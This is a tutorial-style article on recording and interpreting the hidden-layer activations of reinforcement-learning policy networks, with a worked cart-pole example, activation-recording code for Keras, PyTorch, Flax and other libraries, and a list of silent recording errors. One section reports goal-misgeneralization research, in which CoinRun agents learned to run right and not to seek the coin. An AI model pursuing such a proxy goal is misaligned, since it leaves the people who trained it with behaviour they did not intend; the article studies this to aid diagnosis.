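# Recording and interpreting the hidden-layer activations of policy networks

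## Policy networks, hidden layers and activations

A policy network is a neural network that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. It has one or more hidden layers between its input and output, which produce intermediate numbers called activations each time the network runs. Anyone who has the network's weights can record these activations exactly at every step. Researchers average the recordings, plot them, count the zeros, and train small models to predict facts from them. They sometimes also overwrite an activation to see what the agent then does.

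Interpreting the hidden-layer activations of policy networks is part of explainable reinforcement learning, the study of why agents trained by reward act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers. It lists 88 works that build a readable policy, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, and puts the analysis of Q-networks' internal spaces in a separate category, visual analysis.

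### Agents, returns and three kinds of network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. OpenAI's online primer *Part 1* distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from an observation, such as a camera image of a robot arm, which may leave things out. Papers often use "state" for whatever goes into the network. Work on activations does the same, so a "recorded state" is usually an observation.

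Running a policy in its environment produces a rollout, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards in the rollout. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return.

The policy network is also called the actor. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the network usually outputs one score per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The agent then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. When the action is a quantity, such as a motor torque, the network outputs either the quantity itself or the centre of a distribution from which the agent draws it.

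A value network, or critic, takes in the same observation and outputs a single number, an estimate of the future return if the agent keeps following its current policy. The critic never picks actions, but its estimates affect training because the actor's updates depend on whether an action turned out better or worse than estimated.

A Q-network doesn't need a separate actor. It estimates the return for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the largest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks on seven Atari games. Each network took four stacked grey screen images as input, passed them through two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units, and output one number for each of the game's 4 to 18 legal actions. During training, the agent also took some actions at random to explore. A Q-network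 together with the rule "take the largest" counts as a policy network, though its outputs are estimated returns and need not sum to one.

Anyone who records a hidden layer needs to know whether the actor and the critic share it, because training shapes a shared layer to serve both outputs. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) typically shared every layer except the outputs, with a softmax output for the policy and a linear output for the value.

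In other cases, whether the actor and critic share layers depends on the algorithm and the input. *Policy Networks*, a documentation page for the training library Stable-Baselines3, gives the library's defaults. For image inputs, PPO and A2C, which train on fresh rollouts from the current policy, share convolutional layers between the actor and critic to save computation. SAC, TD3 and DDPG, which reuse stored experience, give each its own convolutional layers. If the input is a short vector of numbers, PPO's actor and critic each have two 64-unit layers and share no trainable parameters. In this library, "policy" refers to the class that holds all the networks used in training, so someone who loops over every layer of "the policy" will record the critic as well.

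*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) estimates how sharing a representation between the actor and critic changes the information it holds. The estimates use mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another, and come from PPO agents trained on Procgen, a suite of video games with procedurally generated levels. Compared with a shared representation, a separate actor carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and a separate critic carried 35% more. The separate actor also carried 23% more information about which action the agent had taken between two consecutive steps, while the separate critic carried 48% less. A description of an agent's hidden layer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the layer belongs to the actor, the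 critic or a network they share.

### What a layer computes

A layer takes a vector of inputs x and computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants (the biases), and f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. One element of the layer is a unit, or neuron. The weighted sum that a unit computes before f acts on it is its pre-activation, and the number that comes out of f is its activation. In a convolutional layer the same small set of weights slides across the image and yields a whole grid of numbers, a channel, and it is common to treat the channel as the unit. The output layer normally leaves f out.

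The distinction between pre-activation and activation matters because f can destroy information. The most common choice of f is the rectifier, or ReLU, which is max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a recorded zero means that the pre-activation was zero or less, but its exact value is lost. The other common choice is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The small example policy in the primer from OpenAI has two tanh layers of 64 units, while the Atari networks used rectifiers. A tanh unit almost never outputs exactly zero, so counting zeros, which is sensible for a ReLU layer, is nearly useless for a tanh layer. A more useful check for a tanh layer is whether units are stuck near −1 or 1, where even a large change in the pre-activation hardly changes the activation.

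### A policy with two hidden units

Consider a cart with a pole standing on it, on a hinge. The agent can push the cart left or right and has to keep the pole up. The usual version of this task supplies four numbers, but two are enough for an example: the pole's angle a and its angular velocity v, both positive towards the right. The hidden layer has two units:

h1 = ReLU(a + v)
h2 = ReLU(−a − v)

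The score for "push right" is h1, the score for "push left" is h2, and the policy picks the action with the larger score. In the notation above, W has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and b is zero. The policy makes physical sense because the cart should move right to get back under a pole that leans right or is swinging right fast enough.

Take the state a = 0.1, v = 0.2. The pre-activations are 0.3 and −0.3, ReLU turns them into 0.3 and 0, and the agent pushes right. Four states worked through in the same way give this:

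| State (a, v) | a + v | h1 | h2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | push right |
| (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | push left |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | push right |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | push left |

The columns h1 and h2 together form the layer's activation matrix, H. It has one row for each of N recorded states and one column for each of D units, so here it is 4 by 2:

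H = [0.3, 0; 0, 0.3; 0.1, 0; 0, 0.1]

with semicolons between the rows. A few lines of code will extract the same object from a full-sized network. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, did this for actors with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, trained on three tasks with carts and pendulums. They stored one row per time step, so an episode of T steps gave a T by 400 matrix for the first layer.

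A layer statistic is any number computed from H. The mean of h1 is (0.3 + 0 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.1, and the mean of h2 is also 0.1. Half of the eight entries are zero, two for each unit. The two units are identical by these measures, even though one feeds the score for pushing the cart right and the other feeds the score for pushing it left. If the scores they feed were swapped, H would be the same for these four states, but the agent would push the cart the wrong way.

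### Why look past the return

Return is cheap to measure, and it is the thing training optimises. If it is high, why open the network at all?

One reason is that agents with different goals can get the same return. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran on to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so the training return could not show which of the two the agents had learned.

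The critic had also gone wrong, but in a different way from the actor. Its value estimates were high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times. Someone watching the agent play would have seen only the actor's mistake.

The team found the actor's mistake by moving the coin and watching what the agent did, without examining any hidden layer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also learned a lot from behaviour alone. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, and in most cases then retrained them on a second object. Afterwards they offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. A single score per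 object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly orderly. The tests also showed that features of the first goal still attracted agents after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. Return on the second task alone would not have revealed this.

The case for recording activations must therefore rest on the limits of behavioural tests, which are informative but find only the differences somebody thought to test for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can match on every input tried and still compute their outputs in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from a shortcut that later fails. Their survey is mainly about the transformer networks behind language models, but the point applies equally to a network that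 balances a pole.

A policy can also keep changing after its return curve has flattened. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes such policies, which were tracked with logical rules during training. When the return is bad, the curve doesn't show why.

### What a recording might answer

Researchers can use an activation matrix to study whether the network is able to learn, what information the layer carries, or what the policy uses to choose its actions. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

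A hidden unit that outputs zero in every state is unhealthy because training can't easily repair it. If h1 in the two-unit policy had a bias of −1, its pre-activation would be negative in all four states and its output would be zero. The agent's action scores would then tie at 0 where it should push right. Because ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, no training signal would pass back through the unit, and its incoming weights wouldn't change unless other states activated it.

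Problems can also affect whole layers. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot gripper to pick up an object, using either raw camera images or compressed codes that another network had already learned to extract. When the object was always in the same place, the agents given codes were nearly perfect by 10,000 episodes, while those given images succeeded about 20% of the time. The team concluded that a poor initial representation can lead to a collapse inside the policy network from which training does not recover. The evidence is only suggestive, since each agent had three training runs per task. A network's health also has little to do with which goal it learns, as the CoinRun agents trained well but learned to move right.

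A layer carries whatever information can be recovered from its activations. In the two-unit policy, h1 − h2 always equals a + v, so that sum can be computed exactly from a row of H. The angle alone cannot be recovered, because states such as (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0) both produce the activations (0.3, 0), and no analysis of the layer can tell them apart. The mutual-information figures from Garcin and colleagues measure this kind of information in networks far too large to solve by hand.

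Showing that a policy uses information is harder than showing that a layer contains it. If we add a third unit to the example, h3 = ReLU(v), and connect it to both scores with a weight of zero, the layer contains more information than before. Whenever v is positive, h3 equals the velocity, and subtracting it from h1 − h2 gives the angle. A small model trained on H would correctly find the angle in those states. But the agent would act exactly as before in every state, because neither score depends on h3.

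Barez and colleagues make the same distinction, between methods that find what can be decoded from activations and interventions that test what causes the output. Meyes and colleagues intervened by clamping groups of units to zero and comparing the damaged agent's return with the intact agent's. The two-unit policy doesn't require an intervention, because each unit's effect on the output can be read from the output weights. When 400 units feed 300 more, testing whether an activation affects the action requires changing the activation and checking whether the action changes too.

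## Recording hidden-layer outputs in code

Running a policy network usually returns only the action scores. The software normally discards the hidden activations computed along the way. To record a layer, a program has to either request the layer's output or copy it while the network runs. Which method is easier depends on whether the library stores the network as a graph of connected layers, which a program can inspect, or as Python code to be executed.

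### A second model over the same weights

Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, can store a network as a graph. In its functional interface, the programmer starts with an `Input` object, which has a shape and a number type but holds no data, and then calls each layer on the output of the previous one. Each call adds a node to the graph. *The Functional API* (fchollet, 2019) compares the call to drawing an arrow between two layers. The programmer then defines a model by choosing where in the graph it starts and stops, so several models can use the same graph.

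A multi-output model takes advantage of this. It shares the trained network's weights but stops at every layer instead of only at the last one. Here is a small policy with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two action scores, followed by the model that records it:

```python
import numpy as np
import keras
from keras import layers

obs = keras.Input(shape=(4,), name="obs")
x = layers.Dense(64, activation="relu", name="hidden1")(obs)
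x = layers.Dense(64, activation="relu", name="hidden2")(x)
scores = layers.Dense(2, name="scores")(x)
policy = keras.Model(inputs=obs, outputs=scores)

recorder = keras.Model(
    inputs=policy.input,
    outputs=[layer.output for layer in policy.layers],
)

states = np.random.normal(size=(1000, 4)).astype("float32")
outputs = recorder.predict(states, verbose=0)
for layer, out in zip(policy.layers, outputs):
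    print(layer.name, out.shape)

direct = policy.predict(states, verbose=0)
print(np.abs(outputs[-1] - direct).max())
```

The loop prints these shapes:

```
obs (1000, 4)
hidden1 (1000, 64)
hidden2 (1000, 64)
scores (1000, 2)
```

Each layer's `output` attribute is the placeholder that the layer returned when the programmer built the graph. The list collects these placeholders, and `keras.Model` traces the graph back from them to the input. The first item is the observation, because a functional model counts its input as a layer. The second and third are the activation matrices of the two hidden layers.

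The recorder uses the policy's own weights, not copies of them. The policy has 320 + 4,160 + 130 = 4,610 parameters, and the recorder has the same 4,610. Keras' *The Model class* confirms that models made from intermediate tensors share their layers and weights. A program can therefore build the recorder once, before training, and run it at any later point to see the current activations. Anyone who wants to compare the network before and after training has to save the old weights or recordings before training begins.

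The last line of the code checks that the recorder and the policy produce the same scores. The difference should be zero or close to it. The Keras FAQ explains that a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last few digits, so a tolerance of about 0.00001 is more sensible than exact equality. The FAQ also recommends `predict` over calling the model directly unless gradients are needed, because `predict` processes large arrays in batches and returns NumPy arrays.

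Random states are good enough for testing the code, though a real analysis needs states chosen with more care.

### Where the Keras recipe fails

The recipe needs a graph, and some Keras models don't have one. A programmer can define a model by subclassing, which means writing a Python class whose `call` method runs the layers. fchollet's guide describes such models as Python bytecode instead of data structures, and the FAQ rules out the recipe for them. The layers still exist, though, and still hold the trained weights. If a subclassed policy has two layers named `dense1` and `dense2`, calling them on a fresh input builds the missing graph:

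```python
obs = keras.Input(shape=(4,))
h = model.dense1(obs)
recorder = keras.Model(obs, [h, model.dense2(h)])
```

The programmer has to repeat exactly what `call` does, including any step between the layers. Comparing the final outputs will catch most mistakes here.

A Sequential model, which is a plain list of layers, has no weights until it first receives data unless the list begins with an `Input`, as fchollet explains in *Sequential model* (2020). But in a question titled *ValueError*, a programmer trained a Sequential model that did begin with an `Input`, then tried to access `model.input` and got an error saying that the layer "has never been called and thus has no defined input". Running the model on an array of zeros didn't help.

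The Keras source code shows why. A layer or model adds a node to the graph only when the program calls it on a placeholder. Calling it on real numbers computes the output without changing the graph, so training never gives the Sequential object its own node, even though the layers inside it have theirs. The current FAQ uses `model.inputs`, with an "s", which works. An answer to a similar question, *the layer sequential has never been called and thus has no defined input*, suggests using the first layer's `input` instead.

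An image policy might contain a whole encoder model, which the outer model lists as a single layer, as happens with the autoencoder in fchollet's functional guide. The encoder's hidden layers belong to its own graph, which starts from a separate `Input`, so no path connects the outer model's input to them. The simplest fix is to build one recorder for the encoder and another for the rest of the policy, and feed the encoder's output to the second recorder.

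Missing activations are most likely to go unnoticed when the network uses a layer twice. Suppose a robot's policy passes the left camera image and then the right through the same layer. According to TensorFlow's *tf.keras.Operation*, the `output` attribute returns only the tensor from the first call. The recorder runs without errors and its final scores match the policy's, but the right camera's activations are missing. To record both, the programmer can assign each result to its own variable while building the network and pass both variables to `keras.Model`.

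According to *Keras 2 <> Keras 3 incompatibilities*, Keras 3 doesn't accept outputs nested more than one level deep, which may affect people upgrading old code. A list that holds one list of layers for the actor and another for the critic exceeds this limit. A flat dictionary keyed by layer name is safer and easier to read.

### Forward hooks in PyTorch

PyTorch, the other library researchers commonly use for policies, treats a network as Python code made of modules. It has no stored graph to query, so researchers usually record outputs with a forward hook, a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen module has produced its output. The hook receives the module, its inputs and its output, and can save any of them.

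*Intermediate Activations* (Bhaskhar, 2020) compares hooks with two other ways of recording activations in ResNet-18, an image classifier. The first is to cut the network off after the layer of interest and rebuild it from the remaining pieces, which works for a plain stack of layers but can't reach a layer inside a side branch. The second is to rewrite the network's `forward` method to return additional outputs, which always works but requires maintaining a second copy of someone else's code. Hooks recorded all three layers in the example, including the one in the side branch, without any change to the model.

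The following code applies a hook to the two-unit policy for the cart and pole, whose activations are already known from the hand calculation:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn
from collections import OrderedDict

policy = nn.Sequential(OrderedDict(
    hidden=nn.Linear(2, 2), relu=nn.ReLU(), scores=nn.Linear(2, 2)))
with torch.no_grad():
    policy.hidden.weight.copy_(torch.tensor(((1., 1.), (-1., -1.))))
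    policy.scores.weight.copy_(torch.eye(2))
    policy.hidden.bias.zero_()
    policy.scores.bias.zero_()

recorded = {}
def save_as(name):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        recorded[name] = output.detach().clone()
    return hook

handles = [
    policy.hidden.register_forward_hook(save_as("hidden")),
    policy.relu.register_forward_hook(save_as("relu")),
]

states = torch.tensor(((0.1, 0.2), (-0.1, -0.2), (0.2, -0.1), (-0.2, 0.1)))
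policy.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    scores = policy(states)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

After the run, `recorded["relu"]` holds the 4 by 2 activation matrix H from the worked example, whose first row is (0.3, 0). `recorded["hidden"]` holds the values before the rectifier is applied, so its first row is (0.3, −0.3).

Hooks attach only to modules. If a network applies its rectifier as a plain function, the programmer has to hook the layer before it and apply the rectifier again, or hook the layer after it and record that layer's input. A hook also runs only when the program calls the module itself, not when it calls one of the module's methods directly. If the network uses a module several times in one pass, the hook runs each time, so a dictionary like the one above keeps only the last output, whereas Keras would have returned the first.

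### Tracing the graph

PyTorch can also recover a graph from the code. Torchvision, its companion library for images, has a function called `create_feature_extractor` that does this, and PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* gives the procedure in four steps:

1. It traces the model symbolically. That is, it runs the code on a stand-in for the input and notes each operation in order.
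2. It marks the operations the user asked for as outputs.
3. It removes everything downstream of them.
4. It generates new Python code from what remains and packs it into a module.

For the small policy this takes two lines after the import:

```python
from torchvision.models.feature_extraction import create_feature_extractor

nodes = {"hidden": "pre", "relu": "post"}
recorder = create_feature_extractor(policy, return_nodes=nodes)
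```

Calling `recorder(states)` returns a dictionary with the keys "pre" and "post". The recorder is similar to a Keras multi-output model, and it can capture the outputs of operations that hooks can't, such as an addition between two branches.

The user needs the names of the nodes, which a companion function, `get_graph_node_names`, lists separately for training and evaluation modes because the two graphs can differ. When an operation is repeated within a block, a number is added to the end of its name, as in `layer4.2.relu_2`, the last rectifier in ResNet-50. The extraction function also accepts a shortened name such as `layer4` and takes the last operation inside it, though according to the documentation this may not be the output the user had in mind.

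Tracing fails if the path through the code depends on the data, as in a policy that runs an extra module only when it detects an obstacle. The stand-in input has no values, so there is no way to determine which branch to trace. Hooks work with such a policy, but a hook on the extra module records nothing on steps when that module doesn't run.

### JAX and Flax

Many fast reinforcement-learning codebases use JAX, a library that compiles numerical functions. A compiled JAX function should return everything it computes instead of writing it to an external dictionary, so a PyTorch-style hook doesn't fit well. Flax, a neural-network library for JAX, provides a method called `sow` for recording activations. The programmer calls `sow` in the network code where the activation is computed, and Flax returns the stored values alongside the normal output.

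In NNX, the newer of Flax's two interfaces, a wrapper called `nnx.capture` collects the values. The code below adapts an example from the documentation of OTT-JAX, a library that inherits the method from Flax:

```python
from flax import nnx
import jax.numpy as jnp

class Policy(nnx.Module):
    def __init__(self, rngs):
        self.hidden = nnx.Linear(4, 64, rngs=rngs)
        self.scores = nnx.Linear(64, 2, rngs=rngs)
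    def __call__(self, x):
        x = nnx.relu(self.hidden(x))
        self.sow(nnx.Intermediate, "hidden", x)
        return self.scores(x)

@nnx.capture(nnx.Intermediate)
def forward(model, x):
    return model(x)

policy = Policy(nnx.Rngs(0))
scores, saved = forward(policy, jnp.ones((1000, 4)))
```

Older tutorials call `sow` without the wrapper, a usage that the Flax source code now marks as deprecated. Someone who can't edit the network, or wants every layer at once, can have Flax capture the output of every method. Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* calls this the "sledge hammer" approach, useful for debugging but hard to control.

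In Linen, the older interface, `sow` does nothing unless the caller has marked the collection of intermediates as mutable, as an older version of the Flax guide explains. If the caller forgets the argument that does this, the recording is empty and Flax raises no error. In both interfaces, `sow` appends each new value to a tuple by default. This is convenient when a layer runs several times in one pass, but even a single recording comes back in a tuple of length one.

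Penzai, another JAX library, provides *save_intermediates*, which can copy a model and insert a saving layer at every point. This is recommended mainly for small models because of the memory it takes, and most policy networks are small.

### Tools for large models

Researchers who study language models have built more elaborate tools, and some of them work on any network.

With nnsight, a researcher opens a block of code around a run of the model and writes ordinary Python inside it, as if the hidden values already existed. The library executes those lines interleaved with the real forward pass, so each line gets its value when the model reaches that layer. Calling `.save()` on a value keeps it after the block ends. Release 0.8.4 of nnsight, from November 2026, wraps any PyTorch module, and the example in its documentation is a network with 5 inputs, 10 hidden units and 2 outputs, about the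 size of a cart-pole policy. For the policy above, the code would be:

```python
from nnsight import NNsight

model = NNsight(policy)
with model.trace(states):
    pre = model.hidden.output.clone().save()
```

The nnsight library is most useful for models too large to run locally. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes how it turns the researcher's instructions into an "intervention graph" that a shared computing service can run on its own copy of the model. Remote execution is unnecessary for a policy with a few thousand weights, so nnsight offers little advantage over hooks there except tidier code.

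TransformerLens, a more specialised library, gives the internal points of a transformer standard names. Its `run_with_cache` function returns the model's output and a dictionary of activations under those names. Up to version 2, its developers had to rewrite each supported kind of model inside the library. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead wraps the original models from the Hugging Face library, using one adapter per architecture. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports coverage of 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

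The new version also changed the recorded values. The old loader adjusted the weights by default, for example by folding the scaling steps into neighbouring layers and centring some weights around zero, which made certain analyses easier. The new one keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. The migration guide for TransformerLens describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. Activations recorded at the same place in the same model, on the same input, may therefore differ between versions 2 and 3.

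| Tool | What it can record | Suitable for a small policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Keras multi-output model | Functional and Sequential Keras models | Yes |
| Forward hooks | Any PyTorch module | Yes |
| `create_feature_extractor` | PyTorch models with a fixed path through the code | Yes |
| Flax `sow` and `nnx.capture` | Flax models | Yes |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch module | Yes, but hooks are usually enough |
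| TransformerLens 3.0 | Architectures with an adapter, mostly language models | Only if the policy is one of these models |

### Errors that leave no message

Recorded activations can be wrong even when they have the right shape and the network works correctly. *Inconsistencies in getting intermediate layer outputs*, a PyTorch forum thread, describes a case with two such errors at once. A user recorded a layer of ResNet-50 with both a hook and `create_feature_extractor` and got very different values.

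The user wanted the hook on a batch-norm layer, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, inside the first block of `layer1`. The first error was that the code kept only the part of the layer's name before the first dot, so it attached the hook to the whole of `layer1`.

A second error remained after that fix. The hook stored `output.detach()`, which detaches the tensor from the gradient calculation but doesn't copy its data. ResNet-50 then adds the block's input to that tensor and applies a rectifier, both in place, overwriting the stored values to save memory. By the end of the run, the entry labelled as the batch-norm output held the output of the whole block. Changing the line to `output.detach().clone()`, which copies the data, reduced the largest difference between the two methods to exactly zero.

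The same thing would happen in the two-unit policy if its rectifier were `nn.ReLU(inplace=True)` and the hook did not clone the tensor. For the state (0.1, 0.2), the recorded pre-activations would be (0.3, 0) instead of (0.3, −0.3). The agent would still push the cart right, and the check on the final scores would still pass.

Bhaskhar's recipe also omits the clone. The three layers in that example are recorded correctly because nothing overwrites their outputs. One of them is a batch-norm layer, but it sits in a side branch. A reader who uses the same code on a batch-norm layer on the main path, where an in-place operation comes next, will record overwritten values. Graph tracing can fail in the same way. In the forum case, the extractor had only one layer to return, so it dropped everything after that layer. Requesting both "hidden" and "relu" keeps the rectifier in the graph, and an in-place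 rectifier would overwrite the "hidden" output.

A related mistake, easy to make when moving between libraries, is to record after the nonlinearity when the analysis needs the pre-activation, or the other way round. In Keras, `Dense(64, activation="relu")` is one layer, and its output comes after the rectifier. In PyTorch, the linear layer and the rectifier are usually separate modules, and a hook on the linear layer records the pre-activations. Two researchers could therefore each record "the first hidden layer" of the same policy and get matrices that differ wherever the pre-activation is negative. A Keras user who wants the pre-activations can compute them from the previous layer's output and the layer's weights and bias, or build the network with the activation as a separate layer. For image policies, the order of the axes also differs, because Keras puts the channels last by default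 and PyTorch puts them before the height and width.

Some layers also behave differently in training and evaluation. During training, dropout sets a random share of activations to zero and scales up the rest, but it does nothing during evaluation. With a dropout rate of one half, an activation of 0.3 would be recorded as either 0 or 0.6, and a count of zeros would be far too high. Batch norm in training mode rescales each state's activations using the other states in the batch, so the same state can produce different activations in different batches. It also updates its stored averages as it runs, so recording changes the network. Keras's `predict` uses evaluation mode, but a new PyTorch model starts in training mode and stays there until the program calls `eval()`. Turning off gradients with `torch.no_grad()` doesn't change the mode.

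A correctly loaded network will still give misleading activations if its inputs are not normalised as they were in training. Many training programs normalise observations by subtracting a running mean from each number and dividing by a running standard deviation, and they often store these statistics outside the policy network. Someone who loads only the network and feeds it raw observations is then recording its response to inputs it was not trained on, and the error is easy to miss because the recorded numbers look plausible. Suppose the two-unit policy had been trained on normalised inputs, with means of zero and standard deviations of 0.2 for the angle and 0.05 for the velocity. The raw state (0.2, −0.1) should enter the network as (1, −2), which gives activations of (0, 1) and a push to the left. Without the normalisation, the activations are (0.1, 0) and the policy pushes right.

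Hooks that stay attached cause trouble later. If a programmer runs the same notebook cell twice, two hooks sit on the layer, and code that appends each output to a list will store every state twice. A worse version comes from the rule, in the PyTorch documentation, that a hook's return value replaces the module's output unless it is `None`. Consider this compact hook:

```python
lambda m, i, o: recorded.setdefault("hidden", o.detach().clone())
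```

On the first call, a hook that records with `setdefault` stores the layer's output and returns an identical copy, so the network behaves normally. On the second call, `setdefault` returns the old entry. This replaces the layer's new output, so the rest of the network computes its action from the previous state's activations. Experimenters use this replacement to change activations on purpose, but a recording hook should return nothing.

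For recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one step to the next, the program has to replay whole episodes in order, starting each with the same initial memory that the agent had. The activations depend on the current observation and on everything since the memory was last reset. If the program doesn't reset it between episodes, the first rows of each episode are affected by the previous one. Shuffling the states and feeding them in one by one is worse, because every row then depends on a sequence of observations that the agent never encountered.

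### Tests to run before using a recording

1. Compare the recorder's final output with the policy's own output on the same states. A difference above rounding error points to the wrong weights or the wrong path through the network.
2. Print the name and shape of every recorded array, and check that the number of columns equals the number of units in the intended layer. For an actor-critic agent, check which of the two networks the layer belongs to.
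3. Recompute one layer by hand from the recorded layer before it, using h = f(Wx + b), and compare. This catches overwritten tensors and mix-ups between pre-activations and activations, both of which pass the first test.
4. Look at the signs. The output of a ReLU layer has no negative numbers, and a large table of pre-activations with none is suspicious.
5. Record the same states twice, then again in batches of a different composition. Dropout makes the first two recordings differ, and batch norm in training mode makes the third differ.
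6. Feed in the observations from a logged episode and compare the action scores or probabilities with the logged ones. A mismatch often means missing normalisation or, in a recurrent policy, the wrong memory.
7. For a recurrent policy, record one episode, then a different one, then the first again. The first and third recordings should match.
8. Remove the hooks and run the policy once more. The scores should be the same as before anyone attached them, and the stored lists should stop growing.

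## Choosing the states and the averages

A layer statistic depends on the recorded states as well as on the network. Suppose someone records the two-unit cart-pole policy only while the pole leans and swings to the right. Unit h2 outputs zero in every row and looks dead. In a recording made while the pole falls to the left, h1 looks dead instead, even though the weights are the same and both units work.

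Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, flag units with unusually low activity using a dormancy score, which is averaged over a distribution of inputs that the researcher has to choose. They used batches of 64 states for their Atari agents, and found about the same share of dormant units with batches of 32, 256 and 1,024. A larger batch from the same source reduces noise, but it can't reveal a unit that responds only to something the source never contains. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name the score's dependence on the input distribution as a limitation. Their agent chose the quality of streamed video, so a unit that responded only to slow connections would look dormant in any recording made on fast ones.

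### Where the states come from

The policy's own rollouts show which units are active while the agent performs its task, so they suit comparisons between units or layers of one network. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) took most of their measurements of PPO agents from the latest batch of experience each policy had collected. They counted a ReLU unit as dead if it output zero for every state in the batch. An agent that samples its actions will get into difficult states more often than one that always takes the most probable action, so a write-up should specify how the agent chose its actions.

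A researcher can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, by feeding them all the same fixed set of states. In their 2013 Atari work, Mnih and colleagues collected such a set by running a random policy before training, then tracked the average of the largest estimated return in each state. That curve rose much more smoothly than the average reward. However, a random policy rarely gets far in a game. If a new enemy appears on the second level, a unit that responds to it may output zero on the whole fixed set, even if it has become useful. Pooling states from early and late checkpoints helps. A shared set can also be used to compare two different agents, provided that both contribute states to it.

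A replay buffer, the store of past experience that some algorithms train on, covers more behaviour than the latest rollouts. Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, kept a separate buffer of up to 100,000 training observations for their measurements and used 1,024 at a time. Such a buffer suits comparisons of how much of each network is active across its training experience. However, new states replace old ones, so the buffer's contents change during training, and the current policy may no longer reach some of the stored states. A comparison of checkpoints should therefore use a frozen copy of the buffer.

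Recording only successful episodes keeps long stretches of failure out of the data, so two agents can be compared on how they do a task when they succeed. But it also changes which starting positions are in the data. If one robot gripper lifts the object in 95% of episodes and another in 20%, the weaker gripper's successes may come mostly from easy positions, and its activations will differ for that reason alone. The comparison is fairer if it uses only starting positions from which both grippers succeed.

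Deliberately unusual states show how a layer responds in situations the agent doesn't normally encounter. Moving the coin in CoinRun produced such states. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer of their Space Invaders network on game states from both human and agent play. They concluded that what the network had learned carried over to states its own policy had not produced. Unusual states can also show that a unit that is inactive in every rollout can still activate. But unusual states are poor evidence about normal operation, especially if the agent could never reach them.

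### Separating the weights from the states

During training, the weights and the visited states change together. Mnih and colleagues note that a small change in the weights can greatly change which states a policy visits. For example, if the best action switches from left to right, the data shifts from states on the left-hand side to states on the right. A statistic recorded from the policy's own rollouts can therefore change a lot when the layer has hardly changed, or change in the wrong direction.

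The two-unit policy can show this. Suppose that the agent samples its actions from the softmax probabilities, and that training doubles the incoming weights of both units. The gap between the scores doubles in any given state, so the agent makes fewer wrong pushes and the pole stays closer to upright. Say that a + v was 0.4 or −0.4 early in training, half the time each, and 0.1 or −0.1 later. The mean of h1 is then:

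| | Early states | Late states |
|---|---|---|
| Early weights | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Late weights | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the agent's own rollouts, the unit's mean activation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the unit seems to become less active. But on either fixed set of states, the new weights double the mean. On the early states, they raise it by 0.2, to 0.4, and moving to the late states then lowers it by 0.3. On the late states, the new weights raise it by only 0.05. Because the size of the weight effect depends on the fixed set, it is worth recording all four combinations of weights and states, which takes only two more recordings than the usual two.

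A fixed set of states works only if the network receives exactly the same numbers each time. If the normalisation statistics keep changing during training, the same raw state becomes a different input at each checkpoint. For their robot tasks, Moalla and colleagues set these statistics from an initial rollout of 4,000 steps and did not change them afterwards.

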